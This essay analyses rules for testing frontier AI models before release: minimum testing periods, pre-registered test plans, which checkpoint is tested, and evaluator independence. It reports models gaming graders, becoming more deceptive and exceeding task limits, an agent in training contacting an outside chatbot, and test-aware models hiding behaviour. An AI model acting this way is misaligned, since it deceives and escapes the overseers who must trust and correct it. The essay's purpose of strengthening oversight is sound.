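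Assuming a constant rate makes short periods look more effective than they are, because testers rarely find much while they are still getting their tools to work. If setting up takes five days, a 7-day period leaves only two days of real testing and a 3% chance of success. A 28-day period leaves 23 days and a 32% chance. Preparing before the period starts therefore helps a team with a short period more than one with a long period.

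Automated testing raises the rate of discovery. If it doubles the rate, the average time to discovery falls from 60 days to 30, and the chance of success within 28 days rises from 37% to 61%. The same calculation applies to OpenAI's argument that automation allowed it to shorten its tests. A company can cut testing from 28 days to 7 without lowering its chance of success only if automation makes its testers four times as fast at finding every kind of capability, including the kinds that need an expert.

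Suppose instead that software speeds up only part of the work. It finds half of all hidden capabilities in 6 days on average, while the other half still take 60. The overall chance of finding a hidden capability is 40% after 7 days and 68% after 28, both much higher than before. Yet nearly everything still hidden after 28 days belongs to the slow half, and four weeks of mostly successful testing could easily make the developer overconfident.

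AI systems may also speed up the expert half, since they can already do much of the work of skilled programmers and security researchers. A sensible rule would let regulators lengthen or shorten the minimum period as evidence about discovery rates comes in, but the amendments under discussion only lengthen it.

### Waiting without testing

The simplest objection to a minimum period is that a developer can comply without testing the whole time. In the example above, a team that tests for 7 days and leaves the model idle for 21 has an 11% chance of finding the capability, even though it waited the full 28 days. Idle time is a realistic worry because METR did only brief elicitation on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, even without a launch deadline.

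One answer, which annawang lists as an alternative to counting days, is to end the wait when the developer meets some condition, such as a certain number of expert hours or attempts with a certain token budget. If that is the only requirement, the original problem returns, because a company in a hurry will meet the condition as quickly and cheaply as it can. Requiring both a condition and a number of days works better, since meeting the condition early would not bring the launch forward. The European code partly does this by requiring enough staff, computing power and engineering support in addition to time.

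A minimum can also become a maximum. Once the rule requires 28 days, the company will probably plan its launch for day 29, and a tester who wants until day 35 will have to argue against a schedule that everyone else considers compliant. This mainly affects developers that would otherwise have tested for longer. Outside testers have usually had three weeks or less with a new model, so a 28-day minimum would nearly always have given them more time.

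### Starting early on a weaker model

If time spent on an early checkpoint counts toward the minimum, a developer can start the testing period before it has much to test. Suppose a 28-day period starts with the first checkpoint and the final one arrives on day 21. Testers still have a 37% chance of finding the hidden capability if both checkpoints have it. If it appeared only in the last stage of training, they have 7 days to look for it and an 11% chance of finding it.

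Early access is still useful because testers can build their scaffolds on the older checkpoint and learn what to examine. A reasonable compromise would count only some of the early time toward the minimum. For example, a rule might require 28 days of testing in total, with at least 14 on the final checkpoint. In this case, that would delay the launch by a week.

### Submitting fewer checkpoints

Developers might also respond to a waiting rule by submitting fewer checkpoints, leaving testers with less warning of new capabilities. This is a serious problem if each submission stops training. Under annawang's version, training continues, and developers have a reason to submit more often. A developer that files a hash every week will always have a fairly recent checkpoint whose wait has ended, while one that files only at the end of training must use a much older model until its wait ends.

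A developer could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, each too small to count as "substantially more capable". The proposal makes this difficult by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. If the threshold is 5 points on some test and a developer makes three improvements of 2 points each, the third checkpoint is 6 points above that model and has to wait. It is harder to decide who should run the comparison, since a developer that tests its own model with little effort may conclude that no wait is necessary.

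### Frequent tests and good tests

Frequent new checkpoints also reduce the testing each one gets, because the same people have to test them all. If a developer submits one every week and each waits 28 days, four are waiting at any time. A team that divides its effort equally spends the equivalent of 7 days on each, which in the example again means an 11% chance of finding a capability that only one of them has. The real loss would usually be smaller, since a capability found in one checkpoint is probably present in the next.

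Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, called for comprehensive testing whenever a model had become much more capable or after three months of improvements in prompting, tools and further training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the interval to six months. The company explained that the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

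That explanation is plausible, but it came from Anthropic, which was loosening its own rule and had just broken it. A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says the latest round of tests ran three days over. It suggests this happened because the old policy implied that each round had to finish within three months of the previous one, which is awkward for a team that does not know how long a thorough round will take.

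The three-month rule was in effect a deadline for testers, like those drug reviewers work under. It limited how late testing could end, whereas a minimum testing period limits how soon, so Anthropic's experience does not show that minimum periods fail. It does show that safety rules can themselves rush testers. The 2024 policy kept some of that pressure. It called for testing and the resulting decision to be finished "ideally" within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, and it set no minimum period.

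Deadlines for safety work can also help. Anthropic still considers the "forcing function" of its policy one of its successes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0, the company promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Regular reports ensure that somebody looks at the evidence, but they are less suitable as a schedule for finding new capabilities, which may take longer than the reporting period.

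*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the six-month interval for the models of 2024 but argues that relying on tests from several months earlier would become uncomfortable as models grew more dangerous. The alternative is to test the final model before each release, but that delays the release and so gives companies a reason to rush the tests. A minimum testing period removes most of that reason. To avoid the crowding that Anthropic described, a regulator could require the full period only for checkpoints with a large gain in capability, and only automated tests for the rest.

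## Does fixing the test plan in advance help?

A minimum testing period gives testers time but doesn't control how they use it. A team could spend all 28 days on its easiest tests, or decide on the last day that an unwelcome score doesn't count. A pre-registered plan limits that freedom by committing testers to their tests and pass marks before they see any results.

Medical researchers have routinely registered their trial plans in advance since the 2000s. The practice would probably make AI evaluations more trustworthy too, mainly by making late changes visible. But nobody has measured its effect on capability evaluations. OpenAI has adopted only part of it, and Anthropic tried something similar and gave it up.

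### What a plan would contain

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on AI tests, asks whether the people who built an evaluation publicly registered its design first. The design should cover what the evaluation measures, the types of task, the level of access to the model, and the criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. A plan that a release depends on needs somewhat more:

- **Tests.** The plan lists the tasks and the grounds for excluding one, such as a broken tool.
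- **Elicitation effort.** It sets a minimum for staff time, scaffolds, token budgets and further training.
- **Attempts.** It sets the number of tries at each task and how to score them. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, so the same ability can look like 20% or 89%.
- **Pass marks.** These are the scores at which a model counts as having the dangerous ability.
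- **A combining rule.** It determines what happens when the tests disagree or the evidence is unclear.
- **A record of deviations.** Each entry gives the change, its date, the reason, and which results the testers had already seen.

Evidence is often unclear near a threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. A plan could require the same response in advance, so that nobody has to argue for it as a launch approaches.

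The plan also has to come before the results, which is hard because testers usually try out their tests on older models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a study of how researchers can get the answer they want by choosing among models and settings, offers one solution. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. They then registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a definition of which future models would qualify, and waited for companies to release some. They used one new model for the main test and five others to check whether the result lasted. An AI developer could do much the same by filing its plan before the final checkpoint exists.

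### How a late change can clear a model

Suppose a developer plans three cyber tests of 20 tasks each. If the model solves 10 or more tasks on any of them, it has crossed the threshold. Two of the tests are automated, and the third takes outside experts three weeks. Ten days before launch, the model has solved 11 tasks on the first test and 8 on the second, so under the plan it has already crossed the threshold.

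Someone then suggests that a mark of 10 was too strict and 12 would be more sensible. Someone else points out that the expert test can't finish in time, and the team drops it because the automated tests cover similar skills. In its published report, the team truthfully states that the model scored below the threshold on both tests, and the launch goes ahead.

Neither suggestion is absurd. With a mark of 10, a harmless model that can solve 30% of such tasks would set off a false alarm on at least one of the three tests about 14% of the time, compared with under 2% with a mark of 12. A reader couldn't tell from the argument alone whether the team was worried about false alarms or about the launch. The timing is much more revealing, since the team decided that the old mark was too strict just after a model reached it.

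The changes matter most when the model is dangerous. If it can solve 60% of such tasks, it has about a 13% chance of scoring below 10 on any one test and a 40% chance of scoring below 12. If the three scores are independent, the chance that the developer clears the model is as follows.

| What the developer does | Chance of clearing the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 0.2% |
| Drops the expert test before seeing its result | 1.6% |
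| Drops whichever test has the highest score | 4.5% |
| Raises the mark to 12 on all three tests | 6.6% |
| Raises the mark and drops the expert test unseen | 16% |
| Raises the mark and drops the test with the highest score | 36% |

Real tests share weaknesses, so the first figure is too optimistic. But the two changes do much more damage together than either does alone, which is a reason to record even small changes.

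A plan fixed in advance exposes either change if someone outside the team can get a copy that dates from before the tests, but it doesn't prevent them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers locked their predictions and scoring criteria in version-control software before collecting any data from three leading models. If they later found a flaw, their rules required them to keep the original file as the reference for the experiments already run under it. Tampering with the file would leave a trace in its history.

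A developer may not want to publish a plan that describes dangerous tasks or contains questions that might end up in training data. It could publish only a hash of the plan, the kind of fingerprint that annawang's proposal uses for model weights, and show the plan itself to an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the developer had not altered the file since publishing the hash.

### What OpenAI fixes in advance

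OpenAI divides its capability evaluations into two groups. Scalable evaluations are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives are slower investigations, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessments, that check what the automated tests found.

The framework does not require the company to decide in advance which deep dives to run or what they would have to show. The final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about whether the tests were sound.

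The fixed scores therefore serve mainly to prompt further review. This offers some protection against late changes, because a high score should at least get the Safety Advisory Group's attention. But if every score stays below its threshold, the group may recommend no further action. A hurried team with a poor scaffold could get low scores and never trigger the deep dive that would have revealed the problem.

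Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its indicative thresholds fixed, because the framework does not list them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework also gives no details of the capability evaluations.

Some capabilities are also hard to score. A model can reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for this, and calls for the company to commit to more concrete thresholds beforehand. Without such thresholds, testers can settle every detail of their tests in advance and still argue afterwards about what the scores mean.

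OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, kept the existing framework in force. OpenAI has since begun revising that earlier framework, but the changes described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, not how far in advance to set the tests.

OpenAI publicly records some changes after it publishes results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which includes a correction to the model's scores on a health benchmark after the company found a misconfiguration. The card also names two prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired because recent models did too well on them. This is useful, but the log starts on publication day, so it can't show what changed between the first results and the launch, when deadline pressure does harm.

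### Why Anthropic dropped prespecified tests

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, came closer to setting a pass mark. For the ability to act autonomously, it set a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and listed five tasks as placeholders.

The 50% threshold turned out to be less definite than it looked. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first accused the company of misdescribing it, but withdrew the charge after a commenter argued that the 50% applied to a whole class of tasks and not to the five on the list. The distinction matters because a model that could solve exactly half of the tasks in the class would still pass two or fewer out of five half the time.

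Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tasks in one round of testing. It later acknowledged that its policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy too. The company said the new tasks were a stronger test, and they may well have been. If it had recorded the change in a dated entry before testing, readers would not have had to take this claim on trust.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The company said that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold of concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. It also replaced fixed testing rules, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, with a general requirement to match the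 effort that attackers would probably make.

An affirmative case has an advantage over a pass mark because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. If the evidence is weak, the case should fail. But the same people can choose which evidence to include after seeing it.

The July 2026 version of the policy keeps this approach. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections described in earlier risk reports, but not departures from test plans.

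Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. The July revision settled a question that had come up in discussion by specifying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall rate is constant or slowing. The changelog gives the date and a sensible reason, which is most of what an open amendment needs. But it omits how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold at the time, so readers can't tell whether test results prompted the change.

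No leading developer appears to have publicly registered a plan for testing a new model for dangerous capabilities. The public examples come from researchers studying other questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its protocol and lists its deviations in a separate section, which developers could also do in system cards. The protocol's time stamp predates the preprint, but that alone doesn't show that the protocol was registered before the results were known.

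### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the US government opened its public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

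Registration probably explains some of this drop, since it stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing which one improved. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too, such as ordinary heart care, which improved and left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry sponsorship and changes in what the trials compared treatments with, and neither accounted for the drop.

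Psychology has a stricter version of pre-registration called a registered report. Before the results exist, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

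That comparison isn't an experiment either, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, and 41 of the 71 registered reports were replications of earlier studies. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half had positive results, so replications can't explain most of the gap.

Registration works less well when nobody checks it. Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 published trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009). Researchers had properly registered only 147 of them, and 46 of those (31%) reported a different main outcome from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could tell what kind of result the change favored in 23 cases, and in 19 of these it favored a statistically significant result.

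Ten years later, switching was still common. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals for the COMPare project (2019). Fifty-eight trials had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. The journals published 23 of the letters.

Many researchers thus changed their outcomes despite having registered them. Registration let other people catch the changes, but journals often declined to print corrections. An AI developer that files a test plan but is never held accountable for departing from it would probably do no better.

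### What carries over to AI testing

The basic problem is the same. People who want a particular result make dozens of small choices, and some make them after seeing the data. The differences mostly affect how to write the plan.

Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, while an AI developer with a launch date hopes its model will fail the capability tests. If pre-registration worked for AI, testers would therefore find that more models had crossed a threshold, whereas in medicine and psychology it made positive findings rarer.

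Low effort can give a developer the result it wants from a capability evaluation, which is not usually true of a drug trial. A developer could register a plan with a weak scaffold and a small token budget, follow it exactly, and clear a dangerous model. The plan should therefore set a minimum for elicitation and leave testers free to do more.

A developer in a hurry has a reason to write a weak test plan. One remedy, borrowed from registered reports, is to have the plan reviewed before the results are known. An external evaluator could do this, as could the developer's own safety reviewers if they are not responsible for the launch. The reviewers could ask for a trial run on an older model with a known ability. If the planned tests fail to detect that ability, the plan needs more work.

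The psychology figures probably overstate what a developer could gain. Part of the gap between 96% and 44% exists because journals tend to reject studies that find no effect but publish registered reports whatever they find. Leading developers usually publish a system card for a major model whatever the tests show, so this problem affects them less. A closer parallel is a developer omitting a single test from the card without saying so.

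AI developers also face less outside pressure than medical researchers to fix their test plans in advance. Medical researchers need to publish in journals, and the leading ones refuse trials that were not registered beforehand. An AI developer can launch a model without anyone else agreeing to publish its tests.

### New risks and open amendments

The main objection to fixed plans is Anthropic's worry that they miss new risks, and Astra's evaluation supports it. Partway through, OpenAI built a replacement exploit test about already disclosed flaws. While attempting it, Astra found two undisclosed flaws and used them in an attack. The test was not designed to measure this ability, which is close to the definition of the Critical threshold. A team that stuck rigidly to a plan from before the summer would not have had the new test and might have missed the discovery.

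But a plan doesn't have to be rigid. OpenAI could have taken a few minutes to add an entry saying why it no longer trusted the old test, what Astra had scored on it, and what would replace it. Anthropic's complaint about frequent changes is a convincing reason not to make its board approve every test, but a much weaker reason not to write the changes down. The faster tests change, the harder it is for outsiders to follow what happened without a record.

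Open amendment also has drawbacks. If testers change the plan every few days, the log may get so long that nobody reads it, and a raised pass mark could go unnoticed among fifty software fixes. Testers can also write a good-sounding reason for almost any change.

Making the test plan easier to strengthen than to weaken would help with both problems. Testers could add a test, an attempt or a better scaffold just by logging the change. To drop a test, cut the number of attempts or raise a pass mark, they would need to state which results they had seen and get approval from someone not responsible for the launch date. The log would list these weakening changes separately so readers could find them.

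Even adding tests freely carries some risk, because each extra test can raise a false alarm. In the earlier example, a fourth test would increase the chance of a false alarm on the harmless model from about 14% to 18%. That seems acceptable if an alarm leads to further investigation, but less so if it automatically cancels a launch.

Some tests turn out to be broken, which gives testers a good reason to drop them or change the scoring. The safest course is to publish the results under both the original plan and the amended one. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra's alignment tests. After updating some of them, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's scores on the new versions in an appendix. If the old and new results agree, the change hardly matters. If the model crosses the threshold only under the original plan, reviewers know to examine the decision to amend the plan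 before the release.

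## Which version of the model must be tested?

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so even well-run tests may not cover the version that customers get. The strictest remedy is to require developers to test the final checkpoint before release. A weaker rule would let them use results from an earlier checkpoint if they show that it is similar enough to the final one. Either rule can protect the public from what a released model can do, but doesn't do much about harm that starts inside the company during development, so developers need early tests as well as a late one.

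### Why testers get an earlier version

Testing an earlier checkpoint doesn't delay the launch. Suppose a full round of tests takes four weeks and training ends two weeks before the launch date. If testers wait for the final checkpoint, the launch slips by two weeks. If they start four weeks before launch on an earlier checkpoint, the launch stays on schedule. A tight schedule therefore pushes testers toward older checkpoints even when nobody means to cut corners.

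Testers may not even know at first which checkpoint is final, as happened to METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Giving outside evaluators early access is also a long-standing practice. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that since GPT-4 it had supported outside evaluations on "early model checkpoints prior to deployment", and gave GPT-5 as an example.

### How a later version can differ

The most obvious difference is further training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. As this training continues, models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders asked for. An early checkpoint may therefore behave better than the one that is released. Abilities change too, as they did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that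 AISI tested.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly results can go out of date. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier. If OpenAI had treated 6.1 as a minor update and reused the older model's results, it would have missed the decline. These tests measured alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but reusing old results is just as tempting with capability evaluations.

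Testers may learn more about what a model knows from a checkpoint saved before the end of safety training, because it may answer questions about weapons that the final one refuses. The final checkpoint still has that knowledge, and a user may find a way around the refusals. Testers therefore need both the final checkpoint that ships and a version of it that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside cybersecurity and biology testers models with and without safety mitigations.

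New tools and higher reasoning effort (how much a model writes out for itself before answering) can make a model more capable without changing its weights. AISI found that a larger token budget can do the same. A hash of the weights would not reveal any of these changes.

AISI has suggested retesting a released model when it gains web search or other new tools, further training for a specific field, or a longer context window, which lets it take in more text at once. Outside developments can also be a reason to retest, such as new software that helps users get more out of the model. The same changes matter between a test and a launch, so a rule about versions should cover the model's tools and settings as well as its weights.

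### The final-checkpoint rule

Under the strict rule, the developer freezes the weights, tools and settings, runs every planned test on that version, and waits for the results before releasing it. Any later change requires another round of tests. The main advantage is that nobody has to judge whether two versions are alike.

A developer can also comply by releasing a version it has already tested. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o would have worked this way. The company would lose a few weeks of improvements but keep its launch date.

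The strict rule causes long delays if a model needs repeated repairs. Suppose a full round of testing takes 28 days and testers find a small flaw at the end of each of the first three rounds. The developer would spend 112 days testing before release. It would be tempted to leave the last flaw alone, even if fixing it would make the model safer.

Frequent updates add to the work of testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that it had built automated tests to keep up. This leaves open how large an update must be to need the slower deep dives again.

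### How similar is similar enough?

The weaker rule needs a definition of similarity. Early safety frameworks based theirs on computing power. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supported a short interval by noting that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It reasoned that something else might plausibly change a model's risk within a threefold increase.

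Compute is useful for scheduling tests during a large training run, but it is a poor measure of how similar two late checkpoints are. A new tool or a little more training can change a model's capabilities a lot while using very little compute.

The European code's test for "similarly safe or safer" models is better, but it relies partly on quick benchmarks. Before accepting an earlier checkpoint's results for a potentially dangerous model, a reviewer should want to see:

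- a full list of what changed, including training data, refusals, tools and reasoning effort;
- new results from the automated capability evaluations, with the same scaffold and token budget for both versions;
- new attempts at the tasks that the earlier version nearly completed, since a small improvement would show up there first;
- a day or two of expert testing aimed at whatever changed; and
- a wide gap between the earlier version's results and the nearest capability threshold.

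Testers also need enough attempts to detect a difference between checkpoints. Suppose the earlier checkpoint solves 30% of a set of cyber tasks and the final one solves 40%. With 100 attempts each, testers would find no statistically significant difference about two times in three. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant change" even though the model's success rate had risen by a third.

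Requiring the developer to show that any gain is smaller than a margin fixed in advance is safer. If the two checkpoints really are equal, testers would need about 1,000 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points. That many attempts is feasible for automated tests with enough computing power, but not for expert probing.

How far the model is from the threshold probably matters most. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was so far below METR's danger level that the final checkpoint could have been twice as capable without changing the conclusion. For Astra in August, even a small gain in capability could have determined whether the model had reached the Critical level. A sensible rule would deny the similarity exception to any model that close to a threshold if the developer has not yet put in place the safeguards required at that threshold.

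Two versions may also differ in how often they recognize a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or may only say so less often. Either way, a change that large between two versions would make their scores on alignment tests hard to compare.

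### What developers report about versions

OpenAI published four sets of results over 75 days in 2026: the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The table lists these alongside outside testing of two Anthropic models.

| Model | Version tested | Testing reported |
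|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two checkpoints, which reached Apollo Research 12 and 10 days before release | No formal assessment from Apollo |
| Mythos Preview | Two checkpoints, tested by AISI | Simulated network attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | New model | Safety, alignment and capability evaluations, with outside alignment tests by AISI and Apollo |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | Updated versions of existing models | New results on refusals, jailbreaks (tricks for getting around refusals), health, hallucinations and alignment, among others |
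| GPT-6.1 Terra | New model, covered in an addendum to Astra's card | Results on most of the same subjects |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | New models | Capability evaluations in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |

The October update is the most useful precedent. OpenAI changed the models behind the names Sol and Luna, and it published new test results instead of relying on the old ones. Less than eleven weeks after Astra's release, it reported separate "Evaluations used to assess High biological capabilities" and "Evaluations used to assess Critical biological capabilities" for GPT-6.2.

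Some scores in a new system card may come from an earlier checkpoint than the one released. Outside testers may have worked on an earlier one, as METR did with GPT-4.5. Developers could remove the doubt by reporting each result with the checkpoint's identifier, the test date, the tools and reasoning effort used, and whether anyone repeated the test on the final version. They must already record most of this to run the tests.

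### Apollo's objection

Even a perfect test of the final checkpoint comes too late to prevent some harms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those incidents arose much earlier in development.

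Apollo Research's main concern is internal deployment. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might run copies of itself inside the company without permission or try to corrupt the training of its successor, and either could happen long before release. Apollo had earlier warned that companies may use systems internally before fully assessing them, and discover what they can do through everyday use.

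Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company monitors every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behavior. Testers who receive only a model cannot check either of these.

Its remaining concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behavior. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

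The argument about internal deployment is convincing. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the main model in the July break-in was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule about releases would never have applied to it. The British government's AI Security Institute took a similar view in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

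Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason to test earlier, since a model may recognize an early test too. Apollo also has an interest in the argument it published, because it was already taking steps at the time toward becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with access close to an employee's.

Apollo argues against testing only the final checkpoint, but the reasons for testing it still hold. Someone outside the developer who wants help making a biological weapon generally has to wait for the release, and will then use the released version. Some outside testers have so far received a checkpoint too late to prevent harm during development but too early to be sure it matched the released model.

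### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, partly addresses Apollo's objection. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished safety training. Researchers may also use them in larger groups than the public can, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so testing one copy may reveal little about what thousands can do together.

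The first review comes before staff use a model outside that isolation, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Testers check the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehavior. They test for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave.

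Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety and alignment tests and repeats its automated attacks on the most advanced models. Outside organizations test the most capable ones. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use again to see whether the model's behavior has changed. These alerts come from real work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test.

The reviews have gaps. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but apparently does not have to. The tests reported for the first review mostly concern alignment and monitoring, so a deadline could still leave too little time for the capability evaluations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly reduces this risk, because the company must test for the Critical level well before the final checkpoint exists in order to follow the framework's rule on safeguards during development.

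Problems can also arise between reviews. On September 20, an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest such run.

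### Combining early tests with a final check

A developer can run the slow tests on an early checkpoint and then confirm the important results on the final one. Suppose a full round takes 28 days, a confirmation takes 5, and the early round finishes before training does.

| Schedule | Delay after the final checkpoint | Total testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test only an early checkpoint | None | 28 days |
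| Test only the final checkpoint | 28 days | 28 days |
| Test both, and find them similar | 5 days | 33 days |
| Test both, find a material difference, and repeat the full round | 33 days | 61 days |

If one confirmation in ten finds a material difference, the average delay under the combined schedule is 5 + 0.1 × 28 = 7.8 days. The average stays below 28 days unless more than 82% of confirmations find a material difference. Testers do more work in total, but they do most of it before it can delay the launch.

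METR's quick work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that five days is realistic for a team with its tests ready. Confirmation takes longer when a model is near a threshold, as with Astra, for which OpenAI needed 25 days. Because the first warning came early, the company could use those weeks to strengthen its safeguards as well as to test.

To meet Apollo's objection, the developer should run the full round before internal deployment. Quick automated tests during training would show when a checkpoint had become much more capable, and staff would wait for the full round before using it in their ordinary work. The release would then need only the five-day confirmation. This would move most of the delay from customers to the developer's own researchers, who would wait up to 28 days for a new model.

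The confirmation would still happen under pressure, because finding a material difference adds 28 days just when the company is ready to launch. A developer should therefore set the similarity margin in advance and give the decision to someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

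## Should evaluators be separate from the teams that ship products?

Evaluators should be separate from the people responsible for meeting a launch date, because separation makes them less likely to explain away a bad result. But separation alone is not enough, because it doesn't give them more time to test. In May 2024, OpenAI's separate preparedness team had to test GPT-4o in one week because the company's leaders had set the launch date.

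### Five kinds of separation

A team can be separate in some ways and dependent in others:

- **Reporting line.** The evaluators' manager is someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch, such as a risk officer.
- **Budget.** Evaluators have their own money for staff, experts and laboratory work, and product teams can't borrow their engineers in the last weeks before a launch.
- **Pay and promotion.** Nobody responsible for the launch decides an evaluator's bonus or next job.
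- **Computing time.** Evaluators have a reserved share of the company's chips, so they don't have to compete with the product for them.
- **Right to publish.** Evaluators can tell outsiders what they found, and how long they had to look, without permission from anyone the findings might embarrass.

An outside testing group usually has its own managers and sets its own salaries, but it needs the developer's permission to use an unreleased model and often to publish its results. An internal team may have plenty of computing power, but its members' promotions may depend on an executive who has promised a June launch.

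### How a shared team spreads the pressure

In a shared team, the same people prepare a model for release and test it for dangerous capabilities. Schuett (2023) says in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that model developers often run the evaluations themselves during training. They have strong incentives to release quickly, so they may play down worrying results, "consciously or not".

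If a team slightly favors the convenient answer in each small decision about elicitation and scoring, every test score will be a little too low, even if no one lies. The team will also be short of people for evaluations in the last weeks before a launch, when engineers are most needed on the product.

The earlier example of a developer with three tests shows what separation could achieve. That developer rushed a fifth of its releases, and all three tests missed a dangerous capability 0.55% of the time. Suppose it now gives one of the three tests to a separate team that it never rushes. That test misses the capability 5% of the time on any schedule, so all three miss it

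0.8 × (5%)³ + 0.2 × (30%)² × 5% = 0.1% of the time.

This is better than the 0.16% the developer would get by keeping the shared team and adding a fourth test. But the whole gain comes from the separate team having enough time. If the developer rushes that team too, the figure goes back to 0.55%.

### What developers have published about their own teams

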